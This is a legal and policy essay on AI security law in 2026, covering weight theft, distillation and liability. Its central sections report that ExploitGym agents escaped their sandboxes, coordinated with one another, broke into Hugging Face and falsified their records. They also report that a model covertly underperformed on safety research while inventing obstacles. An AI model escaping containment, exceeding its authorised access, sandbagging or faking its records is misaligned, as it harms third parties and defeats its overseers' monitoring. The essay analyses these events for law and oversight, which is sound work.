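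Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

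Cathedral's legal position depends largely on that dispute. The Justice Department's 2022 policy discourages charges against good-faith researchers, but it would not stop Anthropic from suing. Because customers' contact details were involved, data protection law could require a report within 72 hours if any of those customers were in the EU.

### How strong the defences should be

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for protecting weights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one below it. They identified 38 distinct methods of attack, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one.

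| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agency in a routine operation | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
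| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from 2026, defines the fifth level as security that could "plausibly thwart" such an operation, which is less than complete protection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level and argues that AI will also make less well-funded attackers more dangerous.

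It is hard to tell where developers stand on this scale. The speaker in *Security* says that companies do not state their levels publicly. They have reason not to, since a published weakness would help a thief, but without this information customers and legislators cannot compare companies.

The clearest public statements about security are from 2025. When Anthropic strengthened its security that May, it said the new measures should stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not highly sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, which corresponds roughly to level 3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year recommended RAND's levels for the whole industry, up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but did not claim that the company had reached level 4. A company that loses its weights bears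 only part of the harm, so it will tend to spend less on protecting them than the public would want.

The EU's AI Act covers model theft through its security duty for the riskiest general-purpose models. The Code of Practice sets a minimum close to RAND's level 3, since it describes the outside attackers in almost the same terms. A signatory should keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies and limit access to the people and programs that need it. The Code also recommends background checks for staff with access, inspections for hidden devices and security tests by outsiders. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same result.

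One of the Code's more useful ideas is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. A 500-word chatbot answer takes up about three kilobytes, while a large model's weights might fill a terabyte, over 300 million times as much. If those machines can send out only one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy the weights, whichever password the thief used. That gives the company's security staff time to notice. The limit would not have stopped Ding, because two thousand pages of text are a small file.

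### Why a recall does not work

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and rents the model to fraudsters. The product still works as well as before for the developer's own customers. A market surveillance authority could order the thief to withdraw the model, but a thief who has already ignored the criminal law will ignore that order too.

Copies of a leaked model are difficult to retrieve. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people who had already downloaded the files could keep them and pass them on.

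An injured person would also struggle to sue the developer. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it did not put the product on the market. A developer could argue that it never supplied the stolen copy, especially if the thief had removed the model's refusals.

A negligence claim might go further. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver in Washington, D.C., left a truck unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a stranger drove it away and ran someone over. A federal appeals court held the owner liable because a local ordinance required drivers to lock their vehicles to prevent such accidents. Many other American courts have refused to hold owners responsible for what a thief does. But the reasoning in *Ross* suggests that a law requiring developers to protect their weights could help victims as well as regulators.

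### What the AI statutes require

SB 53 imposes a mild duty to protect models against theft. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. The state can penalise them if they do not follow it, but they choose the level of protection themselves.

The law is much weaker after a theft, because the developer need not report the theft until someone is hurt. That condition suits a faulty product better than a theft. If thieves take a model in March and someone uses it to plan a poisoning in November, the developer must report to California only after it learns of the poisoning and connects it to the stolen copy. Nobody may ever make that connection, because the thief's computer may be in another country and its records out of reach.

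The Code of Practice treats the breach itself as a reportable incident, and its five-day deadline may leave officials time to act. They could warn other developers that the same group might target them next. If the stolen model has strong hacking skills, they could also ask hospitals and banks to fix security flaws faster, before the thieves use it.

Federal law partly makes up for California's injury requirement. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors). The theft of a frontier model's weights from Google would almost certainly qualify. But the rule exists to protect shareholders, so a company can comply without explaining what the stolen model could do.

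### Copying a model through its answers

Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap models from their own large ones. A competitor can do the same with someone else's chatbot. The competitor doesn't obtain the weights, and its copy will usually be weaker than the original, but it avoids much of the work of finding out how to train a model to reason or write software.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for those of busy programmers. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress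 the same month.

When the White House repeated the accusation in April, China's embassy in Washington rejected it as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation in 2025, writing in the journal *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it collected contained many of them. Other critics accused the American companies of hypocrisy because they had trained their own models on books and websites without permission. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

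The numbers don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. At 1,000 words each, 150,000 answers would total 150 million words, a tiny fraction of the trillions in a large model's training data. But a small set of well-chosen examples can teach a model a great deal late in training. The figure for MiniMax is almost ninety times larger and harder to dismiss.

**Contract law** is the obvious starting point, since large American developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. But those terms bind only the account holder. If a reseller opened the accounts and passed on the conversations, the laboratory that used them may never have agreed to the terms. Even if the developer wins, it may have to collect damages from a company with no assets in the United States.

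**Trade-secret law** normally allows people to figure out how a product works by studying it, and a developer can hardly call an answer secret after sending it to a customer. A 2020 federal appeals court ruling on life insurance quotes suggests a way around this. Anyone could get a free quote from Compulife's website, but a hacker hired by a competitor used a program to collect about 43 million. The court held that taking so much of the database could be misappropriation even though each quote was public. A chatbot developer could argue that 13 million answers similarly reveal something no ordinary customer would see. Its case would be harder than Compulife's, because the quotes came from an existing database, whereas a model writes each answer on request.

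**Anti-hacking law** becomes more useful after the developer has banned whoever is copying its model. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. A laboratory that returns under false names after a ban is in a similar position, but one that only breaks the terms of an account it opened honestly probably is not.

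**Export law** fits least well. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Besides, distillation transfers a model's answers rather than its weights. The Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export in its June directive against Anthropic, and legal difficulties followed.

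A developer might have a claim under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which, as revised in 2025, forbids businesses to obtain a competitor's data by fraud or by getting around technical controls. But an American developer that doesn't offer its service in China would be unlikely to win that case in a Chinese court. Developers will probably rely more on identity checks and on looking for the same pattern of questions across thousands of accounts.

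For safety, distillation also differs from the theft of weights because the copier ends up with its own model and decides which refusals to train into it. If that model helps people make weapons, the relevant question is what its developer did to prevent this, whether or not the developer ever queried Claude.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so those weights cannot be stolen. Anyone can then do what a thief would do, including removing the model's refusals and running it without supervision. The Code of Practice's security commitment ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, and it does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

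The danger of a theft therefore depends partly on how far the stolen model is ahead of the best open one. If open models will match it in six months, the thief gets its capabilities only six months early. Someone sceptical of expensive security could conclude that level 5 costs a lot for such a short delay.

Six months can matter, though, because a model that finds thousands of software vulnerabilities is most dangerous before hospitals and banks have fixed them. Releasing such a model to trusted partners first is meant to give defenders a head start. A theft can end that head start without anyone noticing. When a developer publishes the weights, defenders at least get them on the same day as attackers and can test what the model can do.

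If the law treats weights purely as a secret to protect, it also handles theft and open release inconsistently. A company that loses a dangerous model to a thief may have to report a serious incident within five days. If it publishes the same model, it has no theft to report, although more people can misuse it. Cybersecurity law barely covers that choice, because the owner gave permission. Rules on what a company may release have to cover it, and in the EU these are the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce a model's risks before it goes on the market.

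## Which law applies when a model misbehaves on its own?

When a thief or jailbreaker deliberately does something the developer has forbidden, prosecutors can look for that person. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems although no human had told them to. The same actions by a person would plainly have been a crime under the CFAA, but the statute punishes people who intend to break in, and by all accounts nobody at OpenAI intended to. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 come closer to covering such cases. Both cybersecurity law and product law do little about a model that quietly does bad work without breaking into anything.

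### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had no plan to test anything on Hugging Face, a site where developers share more than a million AI models and datasets. It was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure its models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could install software only through a package service on OpenAI's network, and previously unknown flaws in that service let them get out of the sandboxes.

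OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, show that the company's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs leave each other notes in the package service and use it to reach the internet. | One internal team at OpenAI sees some of this. |
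| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents probing the research network. | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of the package service, and takes it offline. | The leaders of the response do not grasp what the notes mean. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing. Agents rebuild their message board and get back online. | OpenAI does not notice. |
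| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face logins and shares them. | OpenAI does not notice. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. | Hugging Face detects the attack and cuts it off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. | The public knows, but not whose agents they were. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the agents. | OpenAI makes the connection and tells Hugging Face. |
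| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part. | Everyone |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded actions and no tampering with the public models and datasets. Hugging Face also informed law enforcement. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

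AI tools that sort security alerts helped Hugging Face catch the intrusion. When its engineers tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender submits it. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines.

### What the agents were after

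OpenAI let a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine the records on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

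Many agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the 898 in the test, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the research paper about the test and inferred that the scorer, the program that marks the results, would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

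In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI said the aim was to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR's explanation fits the records better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution.

Before taking part, many agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, which shows that it was not a misunderstanding. One paused over "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then continued when another agent posted "GO". A few refused and left the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

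METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove confidential details. The investigators had to rely on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading. The agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the records METR evaluated. As far as METR could tell, these false entries were small tests of the technique, so they probably don't change the overall account.

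### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Ballard Spahr. Anthropic blamed a configuration error. It had told the models they had no internet access, but some test environments were connected.

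By late September Anthropic's count of cases had risen to four, and Google had confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies. Outside researchers had also discovered that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, adds that OpenAI had not disclosed the May incidents before then and probably had no legal duty to.

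The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating such events as one problem. It compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures with the UK AI Security Institute's nineteen events and finds that the events came from different failures of control, all during evaluations rather than ordinary commercial use. The difference between OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's also matters for the law. An agent told it is offline may treat every machine it reaches as part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was a real outside company.

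### Access without authorisation

Unlike a jailbreaker, who types text into a system he is allowed to use, OpenAI's agents used other people's logins and previously unknown software flaws to get into areas that Hugging Face had closed to them. Those areas were off limits under the *Van Buren* test, so a court would not need to decide whether a model's refusal counts as a barrier.

It is less clear who accessed the computer. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and a model is not a legal person. A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser agent logs into customers' Amazon accounts at their request, offers some guidance. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, reports that a judge granted Amazon an injunction in March and that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put it on hold. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray explain that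 a later decision went against Amazon because, under the statute, the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website. They add that much may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the website's servers.

That reasoning treats the agent as a tool and looks for the person using it. In July there was no customer, and OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so it could hardly claim that someone else was using them.

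### Whose intent?

The Justice Department's rules make a criminal case difficult. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI says its staff first linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack had ended.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the incident would make it read like an indictment that contains "the defendant's own confession of guilt."

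The substitution matters legally because American law readily holds companies liable for their employees' crimes. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a Portland hotel had threatened a supplier with a boycott, against his employer's instructions. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the company's conviction because he had acted within the scope of his job. OpenAI's agents likewise used forbidden means to pursue the goal OpenAI had set. If they had been employees, OpenAI's ban would not have protected it from liability.

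When an employee commits a crime like this, the company is guilty because the law attributes the employee's criminal intent to it. Voss cites the law professor Gabriel Weil's point that models are neither people nor employees, so the company can't be held guilty this way for what a model does. Ohm's test shows that the models' conduct was serious enough to be criminal, but it doesn't identify a defendant.

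Replacing "Claude" with "employee" also gives a different answer for Anthropic. Suppose a security firm tells an employee that a network is a closed exercise, and she breaks into a real company because someone has plugged in the wrong cable. She did not know the facts that made her access unauthorised, so a prosecutor would probably not charge her. If Claude's reasoning shows that it treated the targets as part of the test, the report with "employee" in place of "Claude" would also describe an accident.

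### Does repetition create knowledge?

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, disagrees. He argues that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. After the second, third or fourth case, letting it happen again is at least "knowing".

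His argument is stronger against OpenAI than it might seem from the order of events. OpenAI's staff made three discoveries before the attack on Hugging Face. They saw agents on the internet in late May, traced the probing of the research network to ExploitGym on 27 June, and found the package service under the agents' control on 5 July. They resumed testing two days later. Different employees knew different parts of this, but that may not protect the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to combine the knowledge of several people into an intent that none of them had.

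Even so, Kajunju's argument treats two kinds of knowledge as one. A developer that restarts a test after a break-in knows that some agent may break into something, but the Justice Department's rule concerns awareness of the facts about a particular access. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Someone who knows that a few agents in a hundred may go wrong, but not where, is aware of a risk. Lawyers usually call ignoring such a risk recklessness rather than knowledge, which requires near certainty.

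### Recklessness and the Morris worm

Within days, several law firms pointed to the CFAA's recklessness clause, section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company creates a plausible case against itself if it disables its safeguards and runs a highly capable hacking model in an environment connected to outside networks.

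There is good evidence of recklessness in the ordinary sense. In May, OpenAI and others published the paper that introduced ExploitGym. Voss points out that one of OpenAI's models captured 210 flags in that study, but only 120 counted because it obtained the other 90 through flaws other than the one assigned. The paper also reported that OpenAI's normal safeguards blocked every attempt at exploitation. OpenAI therefore knew that its models strayed from their assigned targets and that its safeguards worked, but it ran the July test without those safeguards.

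OpenAI's defenders compare this to a crash test. An engineer who removes a car's brakes to study a collision does not commit a crime when the car crashes. The comparison works as long as the car stays on the test track. OpenAI's equivalent of the track was a set of isolated machines with a single controlled connection. A jury could decide either way whether relying on that setup after 5 July was reckless.

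A more basic problem is that section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage only if the access itself was intentional. A neighbouring clause, which covers damage caused without any fault, also requires intentional access. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) therefore covers a hacker who breaks into a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes its booking system, but not a company whose software enters the network without the company's knowledge, however careless the company was.

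Lawyers mention *United States v. Morris* (1991) more than any other precedent. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to demonstrate weak security and had tried to keep the program from spreading too aggressively, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself, and it crashed machines at universities and military sites across the United States. He argued that he had never intended to cause damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute required only that he had intended to access the computers.

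Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to attack programs inside its own test. This difference in intent separates his case from July's, although the two look similar because Morris gave his program no further instructions after releasing it. The same difference weakens another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche, which had deliberately accessed a customer's car through a remote update that damaged it.

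If someone shoots at one person and kills another, criminal law transfers the shooter's intent from the first person to the second. A prosecutor might try the same argument with an agent that was supposed to hack one machine and hacked another. That argument fails here because OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test programs, so there was no criminal intent to transfer.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also considers a criminal case unlikely to succeed. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that such a case would require at least recklessness, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. His definition is stricter than the usual one, but the CFAA requires intentional access, which leads to much the same result.

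In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, draws a comparison with someone who keeps a tiger, leaves its cage unlocked and is responsible for what it does. The comparison is a fair account of who should pay, but it helps little with criminal liability for hacking, because the CFAA contains no offence of careless access. Homicide law does cover carelessness. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, though prosecutors declined to charge Uber.

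### The civil claim

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation. The loss must normally reach $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired outside investigators, so it would easily meet that threshold. It would need to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, not beyond reasonable doubt.

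Hugging Face would still have to show a violation, and the lack of intent would again be an issue. The subsection also bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. Congress added this bar to keep buyers of faulty programs from suing the makers under an anti-hacking statute. A claim that OpenAI trained its model badly or built an insecure sandbox closely resembles a negligent design claim, so the defence would certainly cite the bar. Someone in Hugging Face's position would do better with an ordinary negligence claim, though Hugging Face has chosen not to sue.

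Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, agrees that Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. The effect of such a change would depend on what prosecutors had to prove about the operator's knowledge or intent. If they still had to prove that the operator intended the access, the July case would have the same outcome. If they did not, the CFAA would punish companies for releasing something dangerous, which is closer to product law than to a law against break-ins. As a middle course, Congress could make it an offence to recklessly run an agent that breaks in, which would cover a company that restarts a test after clear warnings but not one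 that had no warning.

### The model as an insider

The EU's Code of Practice avoids the problem of intent because it regulates precautions rather than assigning blame. Its signatories have to protect their models' weights against "insider threats", which include AI models as well as employees. A model could copy its own weights to a machine outside the company, which engineers call self-exfiltration. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* recommends background checks for staff and sandboxes for models.

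This approach applies cybersecurity law to an unusual attacker, and it makes sense in practice. Limiting what a stolen password can reach also limits what an agent can do with it, and the company doesn't have to establish whether the agent had any intent. The comparison with an employee is limited, though, because a bank can call a cashier's last employer, while a new model has no record except its tests. A model can also be running as hundreds of copies within hours.

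The Code's insider rules protect the developer's property from the model, so they did little for Hugging Face, an outsider with no weights at stake. The reporting rules are more useful because the five-day deadline applies to any serious cybersecurity breach that a signatory's model helped to cause, not only self-exfiltration. OpenAI has signed the Code and learned of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

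OpenAI could object that the main model was a research prototype that no customer ever used. The preamble to the AI Act exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes that do not affect people's rights. Klonick (2026) says in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to internal use, which is where this break-in began. The Code is better than most on this point because its framework must take account of models that a company is developing or using as well as those it sells. OpenAI would also struggle to rely on the objection because GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset.

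Ordinary breach-reporting laws require the organisation whose systems were entered to report the breach, which works when that organisation notices. Hugging Face noticed within days, but two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases did not know until Anthropic told them, and a reporting deadline cannot start before the company knows about the breach. Only the developer had the records. A rule for autonomous agents therefore has to bind the developer too, and the Code is one of the few that does.

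### A model that deceives its developer

SB 53's clause on deception applies even if nobody has been hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Parts of the July incident seem to fit the clause. Agents developed a way to make their records show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 records. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not the falsification of records, so the exception for tests may not apply.

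OpenAI could answer that the agents were not deceiving their developer. In every case METR saw, the agents' reasoning about falsified records concerned the automated scorer, not people. That distinction is fair but weak, since false records mislead anyone who reads them, and OpenAI's investigators had to read them. OpenAI could argue more strongly that the requirement of catastrophic risk was not met, because California officials concluded that the break-in did not reach SB 53's threshold. It's hard to say how falsified test records raise the risk of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, except that a model that can hide its actions in a test could hide them elsewhere.

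The Code covers break-ins by a model, SB 53 covers deception by a model, and neither requires both. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that SB 53's central terms have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. It also found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules have a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The events of May and June were of that kind. A regulator who had seen the notes in the package service, the hijacked wiki and the compromise of 26 June together might well have questioned OpenAI before 7 July.

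### Misbehaviour that breaks into nothing

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they used it for some kinds of safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research, over a third fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

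The drop coincided with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some of the tasks sounded bad, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. Instead, the model did poor work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it.

The model's conduct was not a security breach, so the CFAA, the CRA's 24-hour deadline and the Code's duty to report breaches do not apply. The model used only files and machines it had permission to use, took no data and left every system online. Integrity in cybersecurity law means protection against unauthorised changes, and OpenAI had asked the model to write this code, so any damage to the integrity of the research would not count. Similarly, an employee who secretly does a bad job may deserve to be fired, but has not hacked anyone.

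Product liability does not help either, because it normally covers injury and damage to property and leaves a disappointing product to contract law. Suppose a university pays for an AI agent to build a tool that detects dangerous behaviour in other models, and the agent deliberately builds a weak one. The university has wasted money, but nobody has been injured. The university would also first have to discover that the tool was worse than it should have been, and it has no matched set of tasks to compare. If the tool misses a dangerous model two years later and that model hurts someone, the injured person would have to trace the harm back through the tool to a few lines of deliberately weak code.

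The rules written for frontier models fit somewhat better. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must update its safety report when it has reason to think its case for a model's safety no longer holds, and a company that relies on the model for safety research has such a reason. SB 53's deception clause might also apply, since inventing an obstacle is deceptive. But the developer would have to decide that the model was trying to get around its controls and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and few companies would conclude that from the difference between 10% and 16%.

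### Faulty tests or faulty models?

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the summer's incidents on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. He denies that the models outsmarted the people overseeing them, and suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting system. Klonick had made a similar argument in July. She quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and argues that OpenAI's awed description of its own models distracted legislators from ordinary negligence.

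The facts give this view considerable support. Anthropic's cases came from a connection that should not have been there. At OpenAI, many agents shared one set of login details for the package service, and the service itself could reach the internet. Security engineers have advised against both for decades. The agents also used flaws nobody knew about, which no checklist could have named, but engineers usually set up several independent barriers because one of them may contain an unknown flaw. OpenAI calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, had it been running on the test, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The guidance CISA and the NSA issued in October follows the same approach.

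The opposing view is that a better sandbox does not change the model itself. OpenAI's own investigation supports this. It found that several behaviors contributed to the incident, including cheating to get a higher score, persisting with impossible tasks and adopting goals from other agents. A training run that contributed to the main model rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more frequent during the run. That model could still cheat inside a perfect sandbox. Customers will also want to give such agents access to their email, files and the internet, because the agents can do little for them without it.

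OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. But if 1 test run in 50 went wrong without these protections, for example, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 1 in 5,000, and a company could expect about 200 failures in a million such runs. Most customers set much easier tasks that have nothing to do with hacking, so their failure rate is probably far lower.

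The two sides favour remedies from different bodies of law. If the sandbox was at fault, a security agency can write a standard and an auditor can check the network, whereas faulty training calls for a design change, as faulty brakes would in a car. OpenAI acted as though both were at fault. It strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and added training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible.

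No outsider has checked whether the new training will work. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigators to assess whether a developer's planned measures would reliably address the root causes, but METR's own agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it. An auditor can quickly confirm that a cable is unplugged, but no comparable test yet shows whether a model no longer tends to cheat or has only learned to cheat when unobserved.

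For the July break-in alone, Thallam probably has the stronger argument, since decent containment would have stopped it whatever the model was like. His explanation does not cover GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, which involved no sandbox and no security lapse. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but could not identify the exact cause, so even a regulator with full power to order a design change would not have known which change to order.

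## Who pays for the harm, and who can order a model fixed or withdrawn?

Cybersecurity law usually treats a hacked company as a victim with duties of its own, while product law treats the maker as the source of the harm. This difference determines who bears the loss after an AI model hurts someone, and often whether anyone can make the developer change the model.

In May 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring large files, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. Most of the resulting legal duties fell on those organisations, which had to write to the people whose data the criminals had taken. If a manufacturer had sold them faulty boilers, the organisations would have been claiming compensation.

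Who pays for the harm affects how much care a maker takes. Suppose a flaw would cost $3 million to find and repair before release. If the maker leaves it in, there is a 10% chance that attackers will exploit it and cost 2,000 customers $50,000 each, an expected loss of $10 million. The repair is worth making overall, but a maker that expects to lose only $1 million in cancelled contracts has no financial reason to make it. Fining the customers for poor security achieves little, because they cannot repair a program whose code they have never seen. If the maker had to compensate the customers, it would pay for the repair.

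A frontier developer can be the victim of a breach, for example if thieves steal its model weights, but it can also cause one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had to rebuild its own machines.

### Why insecure software rarely leads to liability

Software companies have seldom had to pay for insecure products, partly because their contracts limit their liability. The construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program with a bug its maker knew about, and as a result bid about $1.95 million too low for a job. The licence limited the maker's liability to the price of the program, and Washington's Supreme Court enforced that limit in 2000. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous year, whichever is more. American courts are much less willing to enforce such caps when someone has been injured, and the terms don't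 bind people who never agreed to them.

Another obstacle to product liability claims is that most security failures cost money but injure nobody. In *East River Steamship* (1986), the turbines on several supertankers had failed and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships could not sue the manufacturer under product liability law and had to rely on their contracts. Many state courts apply a similar rule to purely financial losses, such as the wages a company pays while its computers are down.

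The maker can also argue that an unforeseeable crime was the real cause of the harm, as a developer can after a jailbreak. This defence is of little use when a model misbehaves on its own, because no criminal is involved.

Courts sometimes let claims proceed despite these obstacles. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights. Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions of dollars, but in 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence.

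### The EU's new directive

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, removes two of these obstacles for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract, and its liability is not reduced when a third party contributed to the damage. The preamble's examples of such third parties include an attacker who exploits a security vulnerability.

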